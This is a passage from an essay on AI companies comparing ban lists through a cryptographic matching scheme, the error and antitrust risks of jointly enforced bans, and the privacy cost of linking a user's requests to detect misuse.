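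The companies keep only the remainder after dividing by a huge prime number, which makes it practically impossible to undo a step without the secret power. In a small example with the prime 23, $h=4$, $a=3$ and $b=5$, Dana's entry from Alder's list goes from 4 to 18 to 3, and her entry from Birch's list goes from 4 to 12 to 3, so the two match. Erin, whom only Birch has banned, starts at 9 and goes to 8 and then to 6, which matches no entry from Alder's list.

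Alder learns that Birch banned Dana, which is sensitive in itself. It also learns how many people Birch has banned, but not who the others are. If Birch shuffles the numbers before returning them, Alder learns only how many matches there are. The mathematics can't stop Alder from cheating by adding the phone numbers of people it is merely curious about.

Comparing two ban lists also has limited use, because it finds only people whom both companies have already banned. To stop Dana from moving to Birch after Alder bans her, Birch would have to compare its new customers with Alder's list. That comparison would include innocent customers' data, although in scrambled form. It would also work only if Dana signed up with the same phone number, so the companies would soon want to check identities.

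A match says nothing about whether Dana deserved her ban. Suppose each of five companies wrongly bans 0.1% of users, independently of the others. The chance that all five wrongly ban the same person is one in a thousand trillion. If they all enforced each other's bans, it would be about 0.5%, because a single mistake would be enough:

$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005.$$

The difference would be smaller in practice because mistakes are not independent. A security tester, for example, looks suspicious to every company. AI companies would still need a rule like those in Singapore and the EU against relying on another company's judgement alone.

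Under competition law, it would also be safer for companies to share the facts and let each decide for itself whether to ban a customer. American and European law restrict agreements between competitors to refuse a customer, and companies that promised to enforce each other's bans could come close to a boycott. The danger would be greatest if the banned customers included business rivals, such as the Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude.

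### How much intrusion is worth accepting?

The best argument for accepting the intrusion starts with the fact that providers already scan chats one at a time. Combining the sessions in one account gives the same software a little more context, which could replace a cruder policy of treating all users alike. A provider that can't tell a student from someone assembling a weapon has to either refuse both users' borderline biology questions or answer them all. A user who is wrongly refused can appeal and have an answer the next day, but the harm from an engineered pathogen can't be undone, and its victims never agreed to run that risk for the sake of other people's privacy. If the possible harm is that large, even a modest improvement in detection could justify a lot of scanning.

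The best argument against linking requests is that every user loses some privacy from the first day, while the benefit shrinks as attackers adapt. A competent attacker can spread the work over several companies or download a model that nobody monitors, so the system would mostly catch careless criminals, along with innocent people who have unusual jobs or personal problems. The system would also outlast the purpose for which the provider built it. A later government could use it to find people asking about abortion just by adding that topic to the list of what it flags.

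The first argument is stronger for a narrow search within one account, provided that the marks expire and a flag leads only to a refusal or a review. Little would then remain for a later government to use. The second argument is stronger once a provider compares everyone's accounts to find ordinary fraud, because a bank can usually refund the losses from such fraud, and the provider then stores the most requests from innocent people.
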